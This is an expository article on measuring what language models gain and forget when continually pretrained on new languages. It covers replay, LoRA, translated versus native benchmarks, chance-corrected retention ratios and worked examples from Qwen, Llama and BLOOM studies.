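# Measuring What a Language Model Keeps and Gains When It Is Trained on New Languages

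## Adding a language to a trained model, and what has to be measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one by collecting a very large body of writing, cutting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the network's internal numbers, its weights, until it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. This stage is pretraining. It yields a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. A further stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, reason step by step and refuse harmful requests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how such models can go on learning, write the quantity that pretraining minimises as

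$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a passage of $T$ tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. This average is called the loss, and it falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the true next tokens.

English dominates the training text of most widely used open models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that English made up about 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but only roughly 40% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The imbalance also affects scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later model, solved 78.8% of a set of school maths problems in English and 53.2% of the same problems in Japanese.

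Developers who want better Japanese, Basque or Persian often take a finished model and run more of the same next-token training on text in that language, which is called continual pretraining. The starting model is the model before this added training. Its original languages are those it already handled well (usually English, often Chinese too), and the added languages are those the new training should improve. A gain is a rise in measured ability over the starting model. Forgetting is a fall caused by later training, and retention is how much of the starting model's measured ability remains. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, call continual pretraining a practical way to extend a model but say it often erodes what the model could already do.

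### Why developers extend a model

The main reason to add a language to a trained model, rather than train a new one, is cost. BLOOM, a multilingual model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters (weights) and covers 46 languages, but not Russian or Korean. Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), who added languages to smaller versions of BLOOM in *BLOOM+1*, argued that regularly retraining a model the size of the full BLOOM would be prohibitively expensive. A trained model's abilities also carry over to the new language. When Yong and colleagues ran the same procedure on a BLOOM network with random weights, it did no better than guessing on a Russian reasoning test, so the adapted models owed their scores on that test to the earlier pretraining.

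Takase and Honda dispute how much money this saves. They plotted the scores of many models against training compute, which they estimated as parameters multiplied by training tokens. On questions about Japanese culture, scores rose with the logarithm of the compute spent on Japanese text, and models that came to Japanese through continual pretraining followed about the same line as models trained on it from scratch. On maths and general-knowledge questions translated from English, scores rose with the compute spent on text in all languages combined. An English starting model thus seems to bring general abilities but hardly any local knowledge. The evidence is loose, because the points come from unrelated models by different developers and the fitted lines account for only about 60% of the variation.

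### What continual pretraining does, step by step

The first decision is what text to train on. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) describe fairly typical runs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training text was 0.03% Indonesian and less than 0.005% Basque or Arabic. They then trained a separate version on 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of each language, updating all the weights for 10,000 steps on 32 graphics processors.

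Sometimes the vocabulary has to grow before a model is trained on a new language. A model works with a fixed list of tokens, and a list made for English may split a Tamil word into many fragments or fail to represent it. Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, merged Llama 2's list with one built from German, Russian, Hindi and Tamil text, which gave 57,000 tokens. Each new token needs a starting value for its embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network. They proved that if this value is any weighted average of existing embeddings, the model's top choice on old text stays the same until training begins. The model scores a candidate token by multiplying its embedding by a vector that summarises the text so far, so the new token's score is a weighted average of existing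 tokens' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. Mundra and colleagues then trained on 500 million tokens of each of the four languages and 500 million of English. Elhady and colleagues did not expand the vocabulary, because Llama 2's list already covered the scripts they needed.

Next comes the question of which weights may move. Training all of them takes a great deal of memory, and many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and learns a small addition to it:

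$$W = W_0 + \gamma\,AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; B \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

$W_0$ is the frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, and $r$ is the rank, which the developer chooses. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1%.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full training on Llama 2 7B, using up to 20 billion tokens of new text. After training on Python code, the fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the best LoRA model 22.4%. LoRA did better on three English tests of commonsense and science, scoring 61.7% against 54.5% for full training. After training on mathematics, however, LoRA at its highest rank retained no more than full training did, and LoRA peaked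 at 20.3% on school maths problems against 29.3% for full training. For Basque, Elhady and colleagues found that LoRA preserved older skills well but barely raised Basque test scores. By contrast, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that high-rank LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on news questions, with a one-billion-parameter model. Rank and training material both matter, so researchers need to measure both what a model gains and what it keeps, despite LoRA's reputation for safe learning.

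The last ingredient is replay, which means mixing text in the original languages into the new training data. Elhady and colleagues gave English 20% of the tokens in some of their runs. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) taught a small English model Persian and included English text and code equal to about 12% of the Persian amount. Replay seems to matter most early on, since Elhady and colleagues got nearly the same results when they included English in only the first tenth of training.

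Under a fixed training budget, each replayed token displaces a new one. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, varied the replay share in German and legal training and found that more replay reduced forgetting but weakened learning of the new material. Their own method scores documents and favours those with higher scores when filling each training batch. A new document's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a reference model already specialised in that material. An old document's score is the model's current loss on it minus the starting model's loss. Every old document therefore starts at zero, so new text dominates at first and replay enters only as forgetting appears. On German with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this method led to slightly less forgetting than a fixed 17% replay share (a loss increase of 0.028 against 0.035), and the model learned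 German about equally well.

### The basic instruments

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. A common one is MMLU, which has exam-style questions in many school and university subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Evaluators score these tests in two ways.

One way reads the model's probabilities and never asks it to write anything. For a question $x$ and an option $a_i$ made of tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \dots$, the evaluator computes

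$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

and takes the option with the highest value as the model's answer. In the cloze form the prompt contains only the question, and each full answer text competes as a continuation. Long answers lose out, because every extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators divide by length in tokens, bytes or characters, or subtract the log-probability the answer would have without the question; *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) sets out these corrections. A further trouble, described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), is that a phrase may score well simply because it is ordinary language. The lettered form avoids this by listing the options as A to D and comparing the probabilities of the letters, but the model must then understand the format.

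In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models of two billion parameters to find which evaluation setup tracked training progress most reliably. The cloze form won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the lettered form won 20%. Among three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% against 38%. In one Norwegian comparison, two defensible setups ranked six models in largely opposite orders.

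The other way is to let the model write an answer and extract the chosen letter from the text. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses probabilities for base models and written answers for post-trained models. The two methods can agree closely when the setup is well matched. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got 75.2% and 77.2% with written answers and 75.8% with probabilities. The same model scored 21.1% when he read the letter probabilities at a position where the prompt's chat format did not reliably place the answer.

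Many tests also use few-shot prompts, which put some solved examples before the real question to show the model the task. These examples add noise to the scores. Verma reordered the same five examples for a smaller model, and its MMLU score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A comparison of a model before and after training therefore has to use the same prompt, examples, example order and scoring method.

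To test translation, evaluators compare the model's output with a human reference. Mundra and colleagues used chrF, which measures how many short character sequences the two share, on FLORES, a multilingual set of test sentences.

Perplexity can be measured without test questions. It is the exponential of the loss on text held out from training, $e^{L}$, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in a language, but it doesn't reliably show how well the model performs tasks in that language.

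### Turning two scores into a gain or a loss

Let $S_{\text{before}}$ be the starting model's score on a test and $S_{\text{after}}$ its score on the same test after continual pretraining. The simplest measures are

$$\Delta = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}, \qquad R = \frac{S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ is a gain and a negative one is forgetting, both in points. The ratio $R$ is the share of the original score that the model retains. Elhady and colleagues give a clear example with Llama 2 7B and Basque. They used Basque exam questions and Copain, a test they created that involves no particular language. Each Copain prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its items (the largest, say), and the model must infer the rule and apply it to a new list.

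| Measure | Starting model | After Basque with 20% English | After Basque only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque exam questions, % correct | 27.43 | 34.14 | 28.89 |
| Copain, % correct | 44.67 | 43.43 | 20.12 |
| Basque perplexity | 23.64 | 3.35 | 3.58 |

When the training data included English, the exam score rose by 6.71 points and the Copain score fell by 1.24, for 97% retention. Without English, the exam score rose by only 1.46 points and the Copain score fell by 24.55, for 45% retention. Ratios need care when scores are low. The starting model scored barely above the 25.6% that guessing would earn on the Basque questions, and many evaluators correct for chance before comparing scores.

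### Why one score after training is not enough

The model trained without English most likely made a real gain in Basque, although its nearly flat exam score of 28.89%, taken alone, would suggest it learned almost none. Its perplexity fell nearly as far as that of the model trained with English. Elhady and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that a few-shot exam tests both knowledge in the language and the skill of picking up a format from examples. The starting model already had that skill, and the new training damaged it. The 20% score on Copain is below the roughly 31% that copying a random item from each list would earn, which suggests the model often failed to answer in the expected form at all.

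A higher score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned new facts, become fluent enough to use facts it had already learned in English, or become familiar with the test's format. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* partly separates the first two explanations. It divides the questions the model answers correctly in Persian into those it also answers correctly in English, where knowledge could have transferred, and those it gets wrong in English, where it must have learned the answer from Persian.

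Comparing a model's scores in two languages after training does not show what it gained or lost unless the starting model's scores are also known. Takase and Honda tested ELYZA-Shortcut-1.0-Qwen-32B, a Japanese adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It solved 69.2% of the school maths problems in Japanese and 61.6% in English, down from 76.0% and 87.2% for the starting model, while its scores on Japanese culture rose. Without the starting scores, its better maths result in Japanese could look like successful specialisation. Its developers also gave it instruction training after the continual pretraining, so the comparison does not show which stage caused the maths loss.

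Averages can also hide a mixture of gains and losses. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, the mean of four French benchmarks stayed flat whatever the replay share, while results on the separate tasks moved in opposite directions. Showing a trade-off requires several training runs that differ in one setting, such as the replay share that Thede and colleagues varied, and a finding that gains in one ability come only with losses in the other. Measuring one gain and one loss, however carefully, is not enough.

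### Early reports of forgetting

Biderman and colleagues trace the term "catastrophic forgetting" to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who reported in 1989 that a small neural network lost one set of addition facts when they trained it on the next. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) reported the same effect in two early language models, BERT and ELMo, which rapidly lost their skill at one question-answering test when they were then trained on another task. Mixing the tasks in random order during training prevented this, which is the idea behind replay.

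In 2022, Yong and colleagues added German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani, one at a time, to versions of BLOOM with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, using at most 100,000 text samples per language. They compared continual pretraining of all weights with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network. Full training worked best for the smallest model, and adapters worked best from three billion parameters up. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) still gives this advice. Elhady and colleagues later suggested that adapters do better because full training without English data changes the weights too much, while methods like LoRA limit the change. Yong and colleagues also estimated that a language needs about 100 million tokens before adaptation is worthwhile. With less, the adapted model did worse than the original on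 some tests.

Yong and colleagues had much less evidence on forgetting. BLOOMZ, a post-trained version of BLOOM, fell from about 38.5% to the chance level of 33% on a German reasoning test after adapter training on plain German text, so the new training had removed the benefit of the post-training. In the base models, continual pretraining lowered English scores at every model size, but the paper tested this on a single English benchmark and reported it in an appendix.

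## Scores before and after training on paired benchmarks

Most studies of continual pretraining measure gain and forgetting by running the starting model and the adapted model on the same suite of tests. They look for forgetting on the tests for the original languages and for gain on the tests for the added languages. This design takes few resources and is still common in 2026. *EstLLM* (2026) uses it to check whether improving Estonian made English worse, and *ELO* (2026) uses it to judge a training method on Korean and Japanese while tracking English with MMLU. The pair can also be two varieties of one language, as in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, which pairs Québec French with standard French.

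What the two numbers can support depends on how the tests in the two groups relate to each other.

### Translated tests and separately written exams

Many paired benchmarks are a single test in several languages. Researchers have machine-translated MMLU, ARC-Challenge (a set of science exam questions) and HellaSwag (in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description) into dozens of languages. Belebele asks reading questions about the same passages in 122 language varieties, and FLORES contains the same sentences in every language it covers.

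Because the questions match, a gap between a model's English and Turkish scores on such a test mostly reflects how well it handles each language and how good the translation is. If the Turkish MMLU score rises after training and the English score holds steady, the model can answer more of the questions in Turkish and still answers about as many in English. The scores provide little evidence of what the model knows about Turkish history or law, because MMLU was not written to test those subjects.

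Other pairs consist of exams that different people wrote for different languages. Researchers often pair MMLU for English with C-Eval and CMMLU for Chinese, or with ArabicMMLU and IndoMMLU, which draw on exams from Arabic-speaking countries and Indonesia. The exams have similar formats and subjects but share no questions. Each can show whether a model got better or worse at that exam, and a native exam can test local knowledge that a translated one misses. However, scores on two different exams aren't comparable. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, scored 66.6% on MMLU and 49.4% on C-Eval, and there is no way to tell how much of the 17-point gap comes from weak Chinese and how much from a harder exam. Changes in the scores aren't comparable either, so a one-point loss on MMLU and a nine-point gain on C-Eval can't be combined into a net gain of eight points.

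### How well a translated test stands in for a native one

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) paired native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian with machine translations of MMLU into the same languages. They ranked 29 models on both tests and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

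Strong models tend to do well on everything, so some agreement between translated and native scores would appear even if the translated test measured nothing specific. To allow for this, they predicted each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in that language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

| Native test | Language | Rank agreement (τ) | Translated MMLU improves the prediction? |
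|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and health licensing exams) | Swedish | 0.89 | Yes |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 0.88 | Yes |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | Lithuanian | 0.87 | Yes |
| NRK-Quiz (a broadcaster's quiz questions) | Norwegian | 0.85 | Yes |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | Marginally |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | Estonian | 0.72 | Marginally |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | Swedish | 0.51 | No |

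A τ of 0.89 means the two tests put roughly 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about three in four. Translated MMLU agreed best with the native exam where the two covered similar school and professional subjects. The share of culture-bound questions does not fully explain the differences in agreement, since the Norwegian quiz is full of them and still agreed well. The low agreement for SwedishFacts could also come partly from its format, since it is the only test in the set without answer options.

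These comparisons are between different models, which is slightly different from comparing one model before and after training. For continual pretraining the mismatch may well be worse, because the new text is usually rich in the local knowledge that a translated test leaves out. Takase and Honda found this kind of pattern in Japanese. On tests that don't depend on culture, some adapted models got better in Japanese and others got worse, including ABEJA's Japanese version of Qwen2.5 32B. On tests of Japanese culture, every adapted model but one beat its starting model. An evaluator with only the translated tests would have concluded that some of this training hadn't helped.

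*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two ways benchmark builders have responded. For Global-MMLU, a cleaned-up multilingual MMLU, annotators labelled questions as culturally sensitive or not, so that evaluators can score the two groups separately. *Gold vs. Translation* reports that about 28% of the questions are sensitive. INCLUDE avoids translation by collecting questions from local exams.

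### Translation errors and leaked questions

Translation errors also lower scores. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues found that these errors were associated with accuracy drops on the scale of percentage points. The association held after they controlled for whether the model answered the English question correctly and for faults already in the English original.

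A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem because both models answer the same faulty questions. But a question whose translation no longer has a right answer can't show an improvement, so the measured gain in the added language will tend to be too small. Translated text may also keep English phrasing that is easier for an English-trained model than natural Turkish or Greek, which would raise the starting score and shrink the measured gain further.

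A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies, were in a model's training text. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects the results of earlier checks and lists four standard tests in this field, FLORES, XCOPA, XNLI and PAWS-X, as contaminated for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B. If the starting model had memorised some answers, its first score was too high, and a later fall may be partly the loss of those answers. If the new training text contains the test, the later score is too high, and contamination is counted as gain.

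Translating a test doesn't protect it from contamination either. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), researchers trained four instruction-following models on increasing amounts of Arabic benchmark data and then tested them on the English originals. English MMLU scores rose in all four. An Arabic web corpus containing translated MMLU questions could therefore inflate both the Arabic and English scores, which would look like a gain in Arabic with excellent retention of English.

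### Ten languages added to a small Qwen model

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report a clear case of severe forgetting in *MoE-CT*. They started from the 1.8 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba trained largely on Chinese and English. They then trained on 24 billion tokens from Wikipedia and a web corpus, with 2 billion for each of twelve languages. Ten of these were the added languages (Arabic, Indonesian, Vietnamese, German, French, Japanese, Thai, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian). The other two were English and Chinese, so even the ordinary run had a replay share of one sixth.

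Three of the tests for the added languages are short multiple-choice tasks. In XCOPA, the model chooses which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In XNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS-X, it decides whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. The table gives the scores of the 1.8-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary continual pretraining of all its weights.

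| Test | Before, % | After, % | Chance level, % | Points above chance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 48.5 | 29.7 | 25 | 23.5 → 4.7 |
| MMLU (English) | 37.0 | 29.5 | 25 | 12.0 → 4.5 |
| XCOPA | 54.7 | 62.3 | 50 | 4.7 → 12.3 |
| XNLI | 38.0 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 4.7 → 11.4 |
| PAWS-X | 53.0 | 51.0 | 50 | 3.0 → 1.0 |

Judged by raw scores, the model kept 61% of its C-Eval result and 80% of its MMLU result. Those figures are far too kind, because a model that knew nothing at all would still score 25% on both. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With chance level $c$, its score is then

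$$S = p + (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

On this reckoning the model knew about 31% of the C-Eval answers before training and 6% afterwards. When one divides the later $p$ by the earlier one, the factor $1-c$ cancels and leaves the corrected retention ratio:

$$R_c = \frac{S_{\text{after}}-c}{S_{\text{before}}-c}$$

This gives 20% for C-Eval and 37.5% for MMLU. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. This is crude, because models often have partial knowledge and sometimes favour one answer letter. Still, chance-level accuracy at least counts as zero in the corrected ratio.

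Correcting for chance magnifies gains in the same way. The XCOPA score rose by 7.6 points, but because the starting model was barely above chance, its margin over chance grew by a factor of 2.6. On PAWS-X, neither model scored much above chance, so that test provides almost no information about gains.

A fall this steep on C-Eval could mean that the model lost its Chinese, or only that it lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, as happened to the Basque-only model of Elhady and colleagues. But its translation scores also fell, and translation has no answer options, so at least part of the loss was in Chinese itself. English-to-Chinese translation fell from 35.6 to 27.2 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and Chinese-to-English fell from 22.1 to 15.2.

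Grouping the tests badly can also distort the translation results. Li and colleagues report that translation from other languages into English did not improve, with an average BLEU of 21.0 before training and 20.9 after. But that average covers eight languages, including Chinese, which is an original language. Without Chinese, the average rises from 20.8 to 21.7. For translation out of English, excluding Chinese raises the gain from 4.0 points to 5.7. The remaining seven languages include Russian and Korean, which are not in the training mix, so even the averages without Chinese don't measure only the added languages.

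### How much original-language text it takes

Li and colleagues then asked how much replay would stop the forgetting. They trained again on the same 20 billion tokens of added-language text, this time with 50 billion tokens each of English and Chinese, and concluded that at least five times as much original-language as new-language text is necessary. They write that forgetting has "almost disappeared" at this ratio, but the smaller model's scores don't really support this.

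| Model and training | English and Chinese text, billion tokens | C-Eval, % | MMLU, % | Mean of XCOPA, XNLI and PAWS-X, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, starting model | – | 48.5 | 37.0 | 48.6 |
| 1.8B, ordinary | 4 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.8B, ordinary | 100 | 39.5 | 31.3 | 50.2 |
| 1.8B, MoE-CT | 4 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| 7B, starting model | – | 57.4 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| 7B, ordinary | 4 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 58.9 |
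| 7B, ordinary | 100 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 57.6 |
| 7B, MoE-CT | 4 | 55.5 | 42.3 | 58.9 |

With fivefold replay, the 1.8-billion-parameter model still lost 9 of its 23.5 points above chance on C-Eval and nearly half of its points above chance on MMLU. The larger model kept 87% of its points above chance on C-Eval and 91% on MMLU. These results suggest that a small model needs at least fivefold replay, and that this amount is roughly enough to keep the loss mild in a larger one.

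More replay also reduced the small model's gains in the added languages. Its average score on the added-language tests rose by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 with little replay. Replay usually displaces new text, but here both runs used the same amount of new text, and the extra replay made the run with more replay five times as long.

Both models were trained on the same mix, so the table also isolates the effect of model size. After the ordinary run with 4 billion tokens of replay, the smaller model kept 20% of its margin on C-Eval and the larger one kept 77%. Results from a 1.8-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor guide to what larger models will lose.

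Li and colleagues' own remedy, MoE-CT, freezes most of the original network. Beside each feed-forward layer (the part of a network block that processes each token on its own), it adds several copies of that layer, called experts. It trains only the experts, the embeddings and a small gate that blends the old and new outputs. For the smaller model, the researchers varied the weight of the experts in the blend. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered scores on the original-language tests by 0.3 points and raised scores on the added-language tests by 1.2. Raising it further to 0.9 lowered the original-language scores by another 3.1 points without improving the added-language scores.

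### Recomputing a retention figure

In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B. The added languages were Greek, Hungarian and Turkish, and the original ones were English, Chinese and Spanish. Each added language received 8 billion tokens, while the original languages received only 0.138 billion in total, less than 1% of the new text. All the methods compared were trained on the same data. MoE-LPR also adds experts to a frozen network, and a router chooses two of them for each token. A short second stage then retrains only the router as a repair step, so it belongs with the recovery experiments. LoRAMoE, the strongest competitor, combines several LoRA modules in a similar way.

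| Languages and model | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | Belebele | FLORES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Added: starting model* | 23.13 | 30.97 | 29.15 | 33.15 | 55.40 | 34.36 |
| Added: LoRA | 23.89 | 29.30 | 29.78 | 26.93 | 55.19 | 33.02 |
| Added: full training | 25.98 | 33.18 | 35.28 | 33.70 | 77.48 | 41.12 |
| Added: LoRAMoE | 26.63 | 34.17 | 37.17 | 32.81 | 81.09 | 42.37 |
| Added: MoE-LPR | 28.43 | 34.10 | 41.06 | 39.93 | 81.83 | 45.07 |
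| *Original: starting model* | 33.48 | 47.55 | 49.82 | 56.52 | 82.50 | 53.97 |
| Original: LoRA | 28.33 | 37.42 | 41.48 | 39.45 | 75.49 | 44.43 |
| Original: full training | 31.72 | 43.51 | 47.38 | 45.26 | 80.77 | 49.73 |
| Original: LoRAMoE | 32.43 | 45.41 | 48.61 | 47.74 | 82.03 | 51.24 |
| Original: MoE-LPR | 32.71 | 44.62 | 49.12 | 51.81 | 82.36 | 52.12 |

Zhou and colleagues report that their method recovers 96.6% of the starting performance in the original languages, which is the score after training (52.12) divided by the score before (53.97). Full training recovers 92.1% by the same calculation.

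The first problem with this figure is that it averages four percentages of correct answers with a COMET score, which comes from a neural network that judges translations. The average therefore has no clear unit. COMET has no chance level, and even bad translations score far above zero. The starting model got 40.28 in its weakest direction, English to Greek. COMET barely moved in the original languages, which pulled the ratio towards 100%. It moved much more in the added languages, where it accounted for about two thirds of the average gain under full training. Without FLORES, the translation benchmark, MoE-LPR's retention falls from 96.6% to 95.1%.

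The chance level matters more. It is about 25% on all four remaining tests, and one can redo the division for each test using only the points above it.

| Original languages | Raw retention, MoE-LPR | Above chance, MoE-LPR | Above chance, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 97.7% | 90.9% | 79.2% |
| MMLU | 93.8% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| HellaSwag | 98.6% | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| Belebele | 91.7% | 85.1% | 64.3% |
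| All four together | 95.1% | 89.6% | 77.7% |

The model lost about a tenth of its measured ability above chance, rather than a thirtieth. But the correction widens the method's lead over full training from 4.5 percentage points in the published figures to about 12.

The MMLU row also mixes different kinds of test. The English score comes from the original test, the Spanish one from a machine translation, and the Chinese one from CMMLU, a separately written exam. MoE-LPR lost 1.5 points in English, 1.0 in Spanish and 6.3 in Chinese. By itself, the larger Chinese loss could mean that the model forgot more Chinese, or that a native exam is more sensitive to forgetting than a translated one. Belebele has the same questions in all three languages, and on it the model lost 2.9 points in English, 3.0 in Spanish and 8.2 in Chinese, so it probably did forget more Chinese.

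Zhou and colleagues also tested French and Portuguese. The starting model handled both fairly well, and neither appeared in the new text or the replay. The average over the five tests fell from 46.35 to 42.46 under full training and to 45.25 with MoE-LPR. Paired suites usually cover only the languages that researchers set out to keep, so a fall like this one would go unnoticed.

A retention figure also depends on the settings of the run. When Zhou and colleagues halved the learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) in full training, the original-language average rose from 47.94 to 49.73, and the added languages lost only 0.11 points. Even runs with identical settings can differ. The 92.1% recovery figure for full training therefore describes one well-tuned run on these languages, and another run could give a different figure.

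### Ratios from a low starting score

The starting model scored 23.13% on ARC in the added languages, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. The corrected ratio for MoE-LPR would therefore be 3.43 divided by −1.87, or −1.8, which is meaningless. The plain difference of 5.3 points can still be interpreted.

Ratios go wrong well before the starting score reaches chance. Differentiating $R_c$ with respect to the starting score gives

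$$\frac{\partial R_c}{\partial S_{\text{before}}} = -\frac{R_c}{S_{\text{before}}-c}$$

An error in the starting score changes the ratio more when the starting margin is small. On HellaSwag in the added languages, MoE-LPR raised the margin over chance from 4.15 to 16.06 points, a ratio of 3.9. The ratio would have been 3.1 if the starting score had been one point higher, and 5.1 if it had been one point lower. Retention in a strong original language is much steadier, because with a starting margin of about 40 points, the same one-point error changes the ratio by two or three percentage points.

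Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, when they trained models to solve maths problems in English and measured how much of the improvement carried over to other languages. Their index divides the relative gain in an unseen language by the relative gain in the training language. Among three versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the maths-specialised one had the best index, 2.12, but the lowest final accuracy, 19.4%, up from 12.3%. The instruction-trained version had the worst index, 1.23, but the highest final accuracy, 23.5%, up from 22.5%. Yang and colleagues warn about this effect and use the index only alongside absolute accuracy, which is sensible for retention and gain as well.

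### Llama 3 adapted to Chinese

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models*, got more favorable results from a larger and more elaborate run. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 billion further tokens to improve its Chinese and its scientific reasoning. For most of the run, they mixed Chinese and English text at a ratio of 2 to 8, so the model saw about four times as much English as Chinese, not far from the fivefold ratio of Li and colleagues. Like the paper, the table compares their model with Llama-3-Chinese-8B, a separate adaptation of Llama 3 8B.

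| Test | Llama 3 8B | After Chen and colleagues' training | Llama-3-Chinese-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 49.43 | 58.24 | 50.14 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 51.03 | 57.34 | 51.20 |
| MMLU (English exams) | 66.60 | 65.19 | 64.10 |
| GSM8K (English school maths) | 54.40 | 60.80 | 0.80 |
| MATH (English, harder maths) | 16.20 | 28.20 | 3.60 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.59 | 42.07 | 9.76 |
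| MBPP (programming) | 47.00 | 45.60 | 14.80 |

After training, the model's score rose by 8.81 points on C-Eval and 6.31 on CMMLU, but fell by 1.41 on English MMLU. It kept 96.6% of its MMLU margin above chance, coincidentally the same figure that Zhou and colleagues reported without correcting for chance. The 2024 preprint says the gains came "without hurting the original capacities". This slightly overstates the result, since scores fell on MMLU and MBPP, and the abstract of the version Chen and colleagues published in 2025 omits the phrase.

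The higher scores in English maths are not evidence of retention, because the training mix included about 8 billion tokens of mathematics. It also included general English text, about 12 billion tokens of code, and 1.5 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers in science and programming. In early trials, Chen and colleagues saw sharp drops on both programming tests, so they generated new coding problems to counter them. The final programming scores reflect both the drops and the effect of the new problems, and the table does not separate the two.

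The Chinese gains also call for some care. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to sort web pages into topics they had chosen to match the subjects of MMLU and CMMLU, and they adjusted the share of each topic during training. This did not leak any test questions, but it favoured the kind of knowledge tested, so the model's Chinese may have improved less on subjects the tests don't cover.

Llama-3-Chinese-8B has the more worrying results. Its MMLU score fell by only 2.5 points, but its score on school maths fell from 54.4% to 0.8%, and its score on MAWPS, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, fell from 89.3% to 0.6%. An evaluator who tracked English with MMLU alone would have missed these losses and reported good retention. Losses this close to total look more like a model that no longer writes its answers in the expected form than one that has forgotten how to add, though the scores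 alone can't settle which it is.

### Newer results of the same design

Both Qwen studies date from 2024 and rest mostly on models of 1.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by present standards. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) is closer to current practice. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an openly documented, mostly English model that was already post-trained. Each version was adapted separately to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, with 200 million tokens per language and no English replay.

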